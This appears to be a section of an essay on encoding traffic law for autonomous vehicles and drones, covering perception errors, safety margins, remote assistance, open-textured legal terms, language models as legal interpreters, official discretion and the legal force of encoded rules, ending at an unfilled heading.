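Much of the work on encoding traffic rules leaves out perception. *Mind the Gaps*, for example, assumes that sensor readings are correct. One of its rules lets a vehicle enter a junction if it has a green light "and it is not the case that" it must give way to another vehicle. The program uses Prolog's negation as failure, which treats anything it cannot prove as false. If a parked lorry hides an approaching ambulance from the camera, the program would therefore let the vehicle enter on green. This danger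 does not arise in the paper's simulation, which assumes correct readings.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* describes a compliance monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems on real roads with virtual traffic superimposed. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crossings or others with priority, and experts confirmed that all the monitor's results were accurate. But because the researchers generated the traffic, the monitor presumably did not have to detect it through rain or behind a parked lorry. So although the experiment is good evidence that the driving systems handled priority badly, it is weaker evidence that the monitor would be as accurate in ordinary traffic.

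A driving agent can depend on correct readings without its developers noticing. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) describes an agent that learned to drive with perfect perception in a simulator and then usually finished its task. When the researchers removed a vehicle ahead from its input, the agent crashed into that vehicle every time.

### How wide a margin should be

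A margin should reflect the size of the error it allows for. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) presents ProMis, a method that calculates the probability that a drone would comply with the rules at each point on a map. In one test, ProMis made 50 copies of a map of Darmstadt, randomly shifted the features in each to represent the map's inaccuracy, and measured the distance to the nearest road in every copy.

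Suppose a drone must stay more than 15 metres from a road and the map error has a standard deviation of about 3.2 metres, as in that test. At a point that the map places 15 metres from a long, straight road, the chance of compliance is 50%. At 20 metres it is about 94%. To reach 99%, the drone needs a mapped distance of about 22.4 metres, so the map error adds a margin of a little over seven metres to the rule's 15.

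This works only for errors that somebody has estimated, and a building missing from the map has no error to estimate. ProMis can add other evidence, such as the output of a program that detects changes in satellite images. That program found a building missing from OpenStreetMap, the public map the team used, but it also missed some construction sites.

A drone's estimate of its own path can also be wrong. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a palm-sized drone strayed from its intended path at different speeds and headings, then averaged the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might end up. The drone flew between two pads, among coloured blocks that it had to avoid, keep away from or cross slowly. Using ProMis without the learned error, it crashed in 11 of 45 flights, all at the highest of three fixed speeds. With the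 learned error, it completed all 45 flights.

The margin had a price. At the middle speed, the drone with the learned error took a more cautious route, while the one without it took the risky route and never crashed in 15 flights. The method chooses a path by adding up two costs at each point:

> cost = −α log P + β × time

P is the probability of compliance, and the weights α and β set how much the operator cares about compliance and time. A higher α gives safer and usually longer routes. The team suggests lowering it where the caution seems excessive. (It also claims that setting α to zero reproduces ProMis, but by this formula the drone would then ignore the rules altogether.)

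A formula like this lets a large enough time saving outweigh a likely breach. Waldner and colleagues tested a version of their robot that counted each predicted breach as 6.7 cm of extra distance from the goal. It finished about 96% of its tasks, compared with 66% for the law-abiding version, but kept the whole cube out of the centre in only 45% of runs. A cap on the probability of a breach suits traffic law better, because it applies however much time a breach would save. It would also fit the low-risk standard in Britain's self-driving test.

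### Looking up, asking and stopping

Margins do not help with status facts, such as whether today is a school day, because these are either true or false. A van has to look the day up in a calendar. This is usually the easiest option because the operator can do it before the van leaves the depot, but any mistake in the calendar then affects the whole fleet.

One source may also be weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a calendar is right 98% of the time on both school days and holidays. About 190 of the 260 weekdays in a year are school days, so when the calendar lists a weekday as a holiday, there is still about a 5% chance that the school is open. If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the chance falls to about 0.1%. An operator that caps the risk at 1% therefore needs both sources before it sends a van in on a supposed holiday, but one source is enough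 to keep the van out.

When no other source can establish a fact, the van can ask a person. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

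Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo addressed this by giving its cars data about power cuts, so they could look up what they had been asking about.

A person can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US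 accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

The car had already done the right thing, and asking made the outcome worse. Software should treat a reply as one more piece of evidence. If a car is 95% sure that the lights are flashing, and remote workers are right 95% of the time, a "No" leaves a 50% chance that the lights are flashing. That is too uncertain to drive past children getting on a bus, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second person.

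Stopping avoids a false verdict but can cause other problems. Stanford CIS, a research centre on the internet and society, pointed out that during the San Francisco power cut some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. Slowing down can also make the event it is meant to prevent more likely. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a car that slows as it approaches pedestrians on a pavement, who may then think it is giving way and step into the road.

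Carr and colleagues offer a stricter method, called a shield. It tracks every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of those states and leave the agent able to stay safe afterwards. For a van without a calendar, the day might be a school day or a holiday, so the shield would bar it from the lane and allow the detour. The method needs a complete account of what can happen, but no probabilities. For larger problems, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller shields that limit how many possible states the agent has to track at once.

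A shield that only forbids bad states can block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the agent can still reach its goal, which keeps it out of dead ends. For example, the van must check Mill Lane before entering a one-way street whose only exit is onto Mill Lane. A shield also gives remote possibilities the same weight as likely ones. A constable could always be standing behind a parked lorry with a hand raised, and a van that took every such possibility into account could never drive anywhere.

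For Mill Lane, the operator should check the calendar against a second source the evening before, and the van should treat the day as a school day if the two disagree. The van should decide before it reaches the junction, at a point on the High Street where it can wait without blocking anyone. It will still have to judge a constable's signal on the spot, because the constable may be signalling to somebody else by the time a remote worker answers.

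## Words whose meaning is not settled in advance

Suppose the van has every fact right. It is 08:40 on a school day, no constable is in Mill Lane, and the parcel is for a house in Church Road, which the lane joins to the High Street. The van still can't tell whether it may enter Mill Lane, because the order exempts "access to premises" without specifying which premises.

The better reading is that the exception covers only premises that a vehicle has to reach from Mill Lane, so the van should go round. The house in Church Road is premises, and driving through the lane would give the van access to it, but nearly every journey ends at some premises. If the exception covered them all, the ban would stop almost nobody, and no council would bother making it.

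That settles most Church Road deliveries, but not all. If a corner house has a Church Road address but its garage opens onto Mill Lane, the exception very probably applies. If roadworks have closed the other end of Church Road and the lane is the only way to reach any house there, a tribunal could decide either way. The council wanted to keep traffic away from children, but it presumably didn't want to cut off a whole street.

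People usually weigh a rule's purpose as well as its wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments with rules such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates the wording of that rule without defeating its purpose, and both wording and purpose influence whether people think the guest has broken the rule. The Church Road delivery is the reverse case, because the wording arguably allows it but the purpose counts against it.

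### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

"Access to premises" is ambiguous, because it could mean premises served by Mill Lane or premises anywhere. "Safe distance" is vague, because it has one meaning but no exact figure separates safe from unsafe. Everyone agrees that at 60 mph one metre is too close and 200 metres is plenty. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate the same distinction with "harmful", which is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall", which is vague.

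Open texture concerns cases that may not have arisen yet. Suppose a company starts delivering parcels with a four-legged robot that walks down the middle of Mill Lane. It is unclear whether the robot is a "motor vehicle", even though the term may have been easy to apply to everything that used the lane before.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 to show that observation can't conclusively verify most statements about physical things. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes two of his examples. Chemists can define gold by its spectrum, but they might then find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. An animal might look and purr like a cat, then grow to a gigantic size. We define a word only against the alternatives we have met, so its definition always leaves some possible cases undecided.

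Waismann thought of open texture as the possibility of vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* rejects that account, but the dispute makes little difference to someone encoding a law, because on either view a definition that works for everything on the road today may fail next year.

H.L.A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote in 1958 that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the core and lack others. These cases are much more ordinary than Waismann's. Zeifert puts both kinds of case on one scale, from those drafters could have predicted to those nobody could. A council can settle whether bicycles are allowed by adding a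 line to the rule, but it cannot write a rule that anticipates every future machine.

Many writers on encoding law use "open texture" more loosely. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) includes ambiguity, vagueness and contested ideas such as justice, because they all make law harder to encode. In this broad sense, a term is open if its application is unsettled for any of these reasons.

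### Can anyone tell which rules are predictable?

*The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011) observes that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others. It describes an idealised, fully determinate legal decision and proposes judging real areas of law by how close they come to it. On this view, a computer can apply the law where outcomes are predictable, even though open terms make other parts of the law unsuitable. For Mill Lane, the program would handle the hours and the calendar and leave "access to premises" to a person.

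This is a sensible way to divide the work, but somebody has to sort the provisions first, and people disagree about how. Guitton and colleagues had 20 law students, in ten pairs, mark the open words in parts of four European laws. They measured agreement within each pair by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

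The correction for chance matters because most words in a statute are obviously not open. If two students agreed on 90% of words but would have agreed on 87% by chance, kappa would be 0.23. The students' actual average kappa was 0.24 when they worked alone. Each student then looked at the words that only their partner had marked and decided whether to add them, and the average rose to 0.70.

Guitton and colleagues conclude that lawyers can agree on which words are open. The first-round agreement figure is more relevant to a developer who sorts provisions alone. The second-round figure has two possible explanations: the students may have recognised open words they had overlooked, or they may simply have gone along with their partners. The students also rated how open each word was, from 1 to 5. When both partners had marked a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 in the first round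 and 1.3 in the second, compared with 1.6 for ratings chosen at random.

The words on the students' final list appeared in 66% of the clauses. The team had picked laws likely to contain many open words, including the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights, so the share would surely be lower in a parking order. One such word was enough to flag a clause, even if it seldom causes a dispute.

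Clear wording does not guarantee a predictable decision either. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a fictional car accident case and asked which state's law governed the damages. Kansas capped the passenger's compensation for pain and similar losses at $250,000, while Nebraska would have allowed the full $750,000. Some judges applied Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened. Others applied South Dakota's standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both driver and passenger lived.

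The judges reached the designated answer 52% of the time. Wyoming's rule is about as clear as law gets, yet when it led to the Kansas cap and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges followed it. Each group had only a handful of judges, so the exact fraction means little. Posner and Saran suspect that the judges disliked the cap because it left a badly injured person without full compensation.

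Even when everyone agrees on what a provision requires, coders can encode it incorrectly. Thirteen of the fifteen teams that encoded the bankruptcy extract failed on its clear part. Guitton and colleagues use a 100 km/h speed limit as their example of a determinate rule, in contrast to a duty to drive safely. Yet the West Point programmers could not agree on how many times one car had broken a speed limit. These problems don't refute Surden, whose thesis is about the law and not the people who encode it, but even a predictable provision still needs a lawyer's test cases.

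### Is a literal translation good enough?

Many encoders have tried to avoid interpretation by translating a law's words as they stand, without considering its purpose or court decisions. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit to the early projects. Sergot and colleagues saw little difficulty in resolving the unclear parts of the Nationality Act. A team that encoded British benefit rules in 1987 admitted that other interpretations were possible, but did not regard the accuracy of its code as critical to the experiment.

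The OECD still favours encoding prescriptive rules because they leave little ambiguity, and some companies that sell compliance software seem to find a plain reading good enough for most rules. A coder can encode "between 08:15 and 09:15" without researching the council's intentions. A lawyer can also check literal code against the text line by line, and a coder who keeps to the words is less likely to add a policy of their own.

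Critics reply that no rule in ordinary language is free of interpretation. Burdon and colleagues attribute this view to Tom Barraclough and his co-authors, and also mention a two-sentence provision whose grammar alone allowed 48 readings. Australian courts read a provision in its context, so a coder who ignores the context may produce a rule that no court would recognise. Burdon's team faced this problem when it encoded an Australian Act that makes financial firms identify the target market for each product. The Act mixes prescriptive rules with broad principles, and a regulator's guide explains how to comply with it. The team used different methods of interpretation for different parts of the encoding.

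Rules written for human drivers can also fail when a coder applies them literally to a machine. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, cite Rule 161 of Britain's Highway Code, which tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively throughout the journey. A van whose sensors cover every direction at once does not need mirrors.

On Mill Lane, a literal coder might write:

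```
access = destination is a building or its grounds
```

That is faithful to the words "access to premises", but it lifts the ban for anyone with an address to go to. The coder can't keep both readings by staying close to the text, because a program does one thing when it runs. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Grimmelmann (2023) explains that on the simplest view a program's meaning is just its effects, which leaves no room for ambiguity or vagueness, though he rejects that view because it would make every bug correct. The coder can copy the phrase into the code as an undefined input, as the asterisk does in the Mill Lane code. This leaves the law unchanged, but someone still has to supply its value.

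Burdon and colleagues do not object to a plain reading if the coder chose it after considering the alternatives, which seems right. This takes a minute for the hours on Mill Lane, but the exception for access deserves an afternoon with a lawyer.

### Five ways to handle an open term

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the user | The words of the rule | The user's own yes or no |
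| Replace it with a number | A measurement and a threshold | Yes or no |
| Take the strictest reading | Every reading the encoder can think of | Yes only if all of them allow the action |
| Encode decided cases | The facts and result of each case | The result of a case that covers this one, or no answer |
| Ask a language model | The rule and a description of the situation | An answer, usually with reasons |

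Benefits calculators usually leave the question to the user, and most of the programmer-only bankruptcy teams did the same with "undue hardship". An empty van has no user, but a person at the depot can take that role. This suits "access to premises" quite well. The operator knows every address before the van sets out, so a lawyer can decide once how to treat Church Road and the whole fleet can use the answer. It is unworkable for "safe distance", because a van that checks the gap ahead ten times a second would generate 36,000 questions an hour for the person at the depot.

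A developer will therefore want to replace "safe distance" with a number, such as the two-second gap that British drivers learn. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, that is about 27 metres. Whether it is enough depends on the road. If the car in front hits something and stops dead, the van needs this much room:

> stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the van's speed, t its reaction time and a the rate at which it can brake. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the van needs 19.5 metres to stop, so two seconds is ample. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs about 96 metres. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave far more room on icy roads.

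The developer could program the van with the formula instead of the fixed gap, but would still have to decide what the van should guard against. If the car in front brakes no harder than the van can, the van needs only the 6.7 metres it travels during its reaction time. A safe gap on the same dry road might therefore be 7 metres or 20, depending on whether a careful driver allows for the car ahead stopping instantly, and the developer can't work that out from physics.

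"Careful driving" is harder still to turn into numbers. McLachlan and colleagues contrast the rules for car manufacturers with the rules for drivers. Manufacturers' rules on brakes are detailed and technical, so they are fairly easy to encode. A driver's duty of "due care and attention" includes braking when necessary to prevent a collision and not braking when that might cause one. The vague wording lets the duty cover situations that nobody predicted. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also leaves the term open, requiring safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

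Some vagueness may make roads safer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount an argument by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who cites evidence that removing some markings and signals can reduce speeds and accidents because drivers pay more attention to one another. This is a good reason to keep some rules vague for people, but a weak one for software, which does not monitor its surroundings less closely when a rule becomes precise.

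Taking the strictest reading works surprisingly well. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court once ruled that a driver who unbuckled a seat belt at a red light, then buckled it again, had done so "while driving". A developer who had already taken this stricter reading would not have had to change anything. Under the strictest reading, the van may enter Mill Lane only for an address there that it can't reach any other way, so it has to make a few detours.

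The method fails when a duty can be broken in two opposite ways, because no reading is then the strictest. The duty to be "careful" is an example. If a van keeps 96 metres from the car ahead on a dry city street, other cars will move into the gap. The van will then brake to restore the distance, and may surprise the driver behind. The method also covers only readings that somebody has thought of, so it offers no protection against the four-legged robot.

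Decided cases give more guidance than the wording of a rule alone. Suppose a tribunal has allowed a driver into Mill Lane to reach the garage of the corner house. The encoder records that the garage opens onto the lane, which favoured entry, and that the house has a Church Road address, which counted against it. A later trip should get the same result if everything that favoured entry is present again and nothing new counts against it. A van delivering to that garage passes this test, but one delivering to a front door in Church Road does not, so the program should report that it has no answer for the second van.

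It would report that often, because few people take a traffic order to a tribunal, and a tribunal might never decide a case about Mill Lane. The encoder also has to choose which facts to record. If the vehicle's weight is left out, a 40-tonne lorry will pass the test as easily as a small van.

Cases from other areas of law can also affect what a word means. Guitton and colleagues describe a Texan who was 34 weeks pregnant when she was ticketed for driving in a lane reserved for cars carrying at least two people. The US Supreme Court had just overturned Roe v. Wade, and she argued that its reasoning about foetuses could not apply to abortion alone. No database of traffic cases would have contained the decision she relied on. Guitton and colleagues expect developers to track open terms and update them as their meaning shifts.

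### Letting a language model judge

A language model can produce an answer for situations that no case or formula covers, including the Church Road delivery on the day of the roadworks. Some judges have already consulted models about the meaning of words. Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an American insurance dispute that depended on whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

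Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how far language models' answers about meaning depend on the wording of the question. They put 138 short insurance disputes to 15 models, wording the question in nine ways. About 30 people had already given an opinion on each dispute. One version asked whether John was covered, "yes or no". Another reversed the options to "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered. The model gave the same answer under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

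That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Some of the wordings would confuse a person, and one inconsistent answer in nine was enough to count as a failure. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15, was consistent under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The others were mostly small or deliberately basic models, and all are now several generations old. Still, reversing the order of "yes or no" in a question should never change who wins a case.

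The match with human opinion was moderate. At its best, GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 83% of disputes, even after the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between its yes and no answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint leaked through the floor. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did.

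Models can also give different answers when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 American appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. They put each one to three models 20 times, asking who should win, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only different weightings of the arguments.

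GPT-5, a newer model, did much better on an easier task. Posner and Saran gave it the same materials as the 61 judges, 25 times for each of the eight versions of the accident case. It reached the designated answer in all 200 runs, under both Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard. Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges. In Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), models decided more like law students than like judges in 12 of 14 replications. The students had followed precedent more closely than the judges did.

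This is strong evidence that recent models can apply a standard consistently once its meaning is fixed. It is weaker evidence about open terms, because the experiment was designed so that the standard had one right answer. Posner and Saran doubt whether South Dakota's law dictates that answer. If the law leaves judges a choice, some of the human "errors" were legitimate decisions, and GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it always made the same choice.

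Making the same choice every time can also cause problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a word's several legitimate meanings and presents it as the answer. They accept that a model often has to pick one to be useful, and object only when this does harm, for example by taking the choice away from people who have to answer for it in public. A court that picks one meaning gives its reasons under its own name, and the losing side can often appeal. A van that queries a model about "access to premises" gets a single reading, which every other van with the same model may share, and people outside the company may never learn that there was a choice.

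An operator could instead have the model report whether the meaning is settled. The operator would ask the question in several wordings, allow "unclear" as an answer, and send any disagreement among the answers to a lawyer. This would catch some open terms but miss others. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study were mostly unstable on different questions from one another, so a split vote depends more on the model than on the law. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, although judges had disagreed about every one.

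## Discretion, lawful exceptions and the final say of courts

Some outcomes remain undecided even when every word of a rule is clear. The Mill Lane order lets vehicles in "as directed by a constable". At 08:40 a constable may wave the van through because a lorry has broken down on the High Street, and a minute later stop an identical van because a class is crossing. Both uses of discretion are lawful, and until the constable decides, there is no right answer for the van to look up or work out.

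Suppose constables waved in 19 of the fleet's last 20 vans. The fleet can use that record to predict access when planning a route, but it does not give the next van permission to enter. The code has to take the direction as an input from the constable, however predictable the constable is.

### Permission, excuse and tolerance

A driver who breaks a rule for a good reason has no permission beforehand, unlike one whom a constable has waved in, and a court may decide months later that the driver had no excuse. For example, a van may have to swerve across a solid white line if a child runs out between parked cars. Manas and colleagues note that a human driver might then plead necessity, a defence that excuses breaking a rule to prevent greater harm. English courts accept a narrow version of it for drivers who reasonably fear death or serious injury.

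Tolerance is different again. When police ignore a car doing 32 mph in a 30 mph zone, the driver has still committed an offence, and the police could start issuing tickets at any time.

| What happens | Is it lawful? | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constable waves the van into Mill Lane | Yes | The constable | Before the van enters |
| The van swerves over a solid line to miss a child | Only if the excuse succeeds | A court, if anyone brings a case | Afterwards |
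| The van does 32 mph and nobody acts | No | Police or prosecutors | Afterwards, if at all |

A programmer can easily merge all three:

```
acceptable = lawful or directedIn or emergency or rarelyEnforced
```

Each input produces the same "true", so the log will not show which of them the van relied on. If the police announce a crackdown on speeding, the operator has to find and remove the tolerance without changing the emergency rule. Tolerance also protects a van less than a person, because a human driving at 32 mph usually leaves no record, while the van logs its own speeding and could lose its authorisation as a result.

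The same manoeuvre may be allowed by a written exception in one country and merely tolerated in another. A British driver may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, and an encoder can treat this written exception like any other. In France, a human driver stuck behind an obstruction waits a while, checks the opposite lane and crosses the line. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, wanted an automated vehicle to be able to do the same instead of waiting forever. They cite a French rule that vehicles must keep to the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". But that rule is about leaving the roadway, and a parked car is hardly an emergency, however long the driver has waited behind it. French drivers who cross the line are probably relying on tolerance.

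Researchers have tried to build legal exceptions into the software. In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a system with base rules and layers of exceptions, which logs an otherwise illegal manoeuvre as legally permissible if an emergency exception covered it. The log is useful evidence, but the entry "permissible" is only the company's opinion that it has a defence. They also describe "rulebooks" that rank ethical rules above traffic law, which in effect makes an exception to the law when the two conflict. A company can rank its own priorities this way, but doing so cannot create a legal exception, and a court may reject the ranking.

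### Why fixed limits do not capture traffic law

The simplest way to make a machine obey a rule is to build it so that it cannot break it, as with a moped that cannot exceed a set speed. Researchers call this regimentation. Prakken (2016), in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, argues that regimentation has limited value for systems that choose their own actions, because designers cannot fully predict what situations such systems will face or what they will do.

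Prakken gives the example of a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on such roads for safety. State law forbids driving so slowly as to "impede or block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. The cap was harmless on an empty road but possibly illegal on a busy one, so no single cap would have been right for both.

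Dutch traffic law also sets priorities among rules, signs and instructions. Signs outrank general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and an authorised official's instructions outrank them all. A broad statutory ban on endangering or obstructing traffic also outranks the detailed rules, so an act that a detailed rule allows may still be illegal. Drivers must keep right as far as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam or when an officer directs them left. An engineer therefore can't program each provision as a separate limit, because what the car must do depends on how all the provisions combine.

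Prakken's other, more controversial reason is that some acts are illegal but socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit in a queue of cars all doing the same, or crossing on a red pedestrian light at night with no traffic in sight. He concludes that an autonomous system's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one consideration alongside social conventions, goals and common sense.

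Prakken considers two alternatives to fixed limits. The vehicle could reason with encoded rules as it drives, or it could learn lawful behaviour from many examples. Both designs would probably need some encoded version of the law, because engineers who train a car still have to check the result against something. A logic-based system can handle written exceptions and priorities well, but it cannot detect when an unwritten exception is needed. For vague terms, Prakken has suggested that government and industry agree on standards, perhaps drawing on insurers' guidelines. A car does not need the full legal meaning of "danger" if its driving policy keeps it clear of the doubtful cases.

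Most of this holds up well, although language models have since made it easier to notice an unwritten exception. The advice to weigh the law against convention is the weak point. A driver who speeds to keep up with traffic makes one decision and is responsible for it. *Mind the Gaps* points out that an automated vehicle's general rules of behaviour have to be fixed when it is built, since no human makes decisions during the drive. A "rule-guided" fleet would therefore carry out a company's standing policy of breaking the law in certain situations. If the policy is sensible, the company should ask the legislature for a written exception, like the British one for solid lines.

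Prakken also thinks an autonomous system does not have to explain why its behaviour is lawful, because a log file may be enough if a case reaches court. *Mind the Gaps* treats understandable explanations as crucial. Prakken is surely right about most journeys. But a log of only positions and speeds would not show whether the van had mistaken a cyclist's wave for a constable's, so it should also record the permission or excuse the van acted on.

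### Removing discretion when the law is written

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving officials less to decide. Since 2018, Denmark has assessed whether new bills are suited to digital administration, and it asks its ministries to use objective criteria where no professional judgement is needed. *Digital-ready legislation in Denmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) gives an example from the official guidance, in which "most of the year" becomes "more than 250 calendar days a year".

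There is a good case for replacing discretion with objective criteria. Two officials may disagree about what "most of the year" means, but a computer can check a threshold of 250 days. Interoperable Europe's *Reducing administrative burdens with digital-ready legislation* (2020) describes Danish environmental zones, where the law sets objective criteria for matters such as who is responsible for a vehicle in the zone. The alternative, discretionary checks by people, would have cost more and probably led to more errors and cheating. In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, Gøtze (2024) criticises the Danish programme but accepts that it can make decisions faster and more uniform. Its supporters also argue that it gives staff more time for hard cases, such as those about a child's welfare.

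Prakken cites research on benefit offices in which rule-based systems greatly reduced errors by officials who did not know all the rules or got lost in complicated ones. Officials could still depart from the systems' recommendations, so the research supports automating the logic of the rules much more strongly than it supports abolishing the official's choice. Justesen and Plesner (2018), in *From discretion to algorithms*, interviewed managers across the Danish public sector and found that they portrayed people as a source of mistakes, delay and bias, though these interviews are not evidence of how often staff are wrong.

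One objection to the new wording is that it requires 251 days, whereas 183 days is most of a year in ordinary language. It therefore wrongly excludes anyone with 183 to 250 days, unless Parliament meant to exclude them. Another objection is that objective criteria tend to multiply, as Denmark found with its Early Pension.

The Social Democrats promised this pension before the 2019 election as a right for people who had worked since they were young, based on objective criteria instead of an individual assessment. At first, an applicant aged 61 needed 42 years in the labour market to retire one year early and 44 years to retire three years early. Encoding the test takes more than these thresholds, because the drafters also had to write rules for apprenticeships, part-time jobs, self-employment, parental leave and years abroad. Røhl and colleagues count another 64 sections in the accompanying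 executive order.

The agency that ran the scheme struggled with these rules too. When the national appeals board ruled on five complaints together, it corrected the agency's interpretation in every one. In one case, the agency had used a rate of 36.21 kroner instead of 32.84 to convert old earnings into working hours, which would credit the applicant with about 9% too few. (The board presumably chose these cases because they raised questions of principle, so they do not show how often the agency was wrong.)

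The objective criteria did not remove judgement either. Far more applicants than expected needed old records from the national archives, where staff had to search largely by hand, and someone then had to decide what the records proved. One man had a statement from his employer, some income figures and a reference to wage statistics. The board accepted that he had probably earned the average wage in construction as a teenager, which entitled him to three years of early pension. A computer could have added up his years of work, but a person first had to decide whether to accept his evidence.

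Røhl and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to haste, because the government wanted to keep its promise quickly. Their deeper explanation is that rules cannot be both simple and objective when the lives they govern are not simple. Gøtze adds that officials cannot adjust a rigid rule as they gain experience with it, so correcting a mistake requires new legislation.

Fixed hours on Mill Lane let the van plan its route before leaving the depot, and nobody would benefit from giving an official discretion over them. But if the council deleted the exception for constables to simplify the code, nobody could send traffic down the lane to get it away from a gas leak on the High Street.

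### What legal force an encoded rule has

A government that publishes an encoded rule also has to decide what legal standing the encoding has. Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues (2020) consider three possibilities in *Comments on Cracking The Code*, a response by Australian researchers to the OECD's draft.

Jeffrey Barnes thinks code cannot be binding law if that means courts must accept the program's answer, because in Australia this would breach the separation of powers. Even where a constitution allowed it, judges would have to decide what happens when the program has a bug or conflicts with another section of the same Act. A legislature could still enact a few lines of code, as it already does with formulas and tables, and leave courts to interpret them.

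The code could instead be official guidance. Barnes compares it to the worked examples in some Acts, which help a reader but give way if they conflict with the rule. To have even that much weight, the code would have to go through Parliament with the bill, in a form that members without technical training could follow. If a department wrote the code afterwards, a court would regard it as self-serving and would not use it to interpret the Act.

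The remaining possibility is that the code is one interpretation of the law among several, which helps officials with routine work but has no special authority. Barnes thinks calling such code "official" would be misleading. Britain's digital traffic orders are closer to this than their name suggests, because the paper order prevails if the two conflict.

The law does not always protect people who rely on an official output. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer called Pintarich a letter accepting A$839,115.43 as a lump sum that included interest. He paid in full. The office then demanded about A$335,000 more in interest. An official had typed some details into a template and had not read the letter that the system produced. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court agreed that the letter appeared to waive the remaining interest, but held that there was no decision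 to waive it, because a decision required someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and nobody had done so.

The reasoning in *Pintarich* could apply to a fully automatic permit system, although the case was not about encoded law. If no official has considered an application, an Australian driver who receives a permit by email may have less legal protection than they would expect from the email. A legislature can prevent this by passing a law that treats the system's output as the authority's decision.

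### Keeping the rule open to argument

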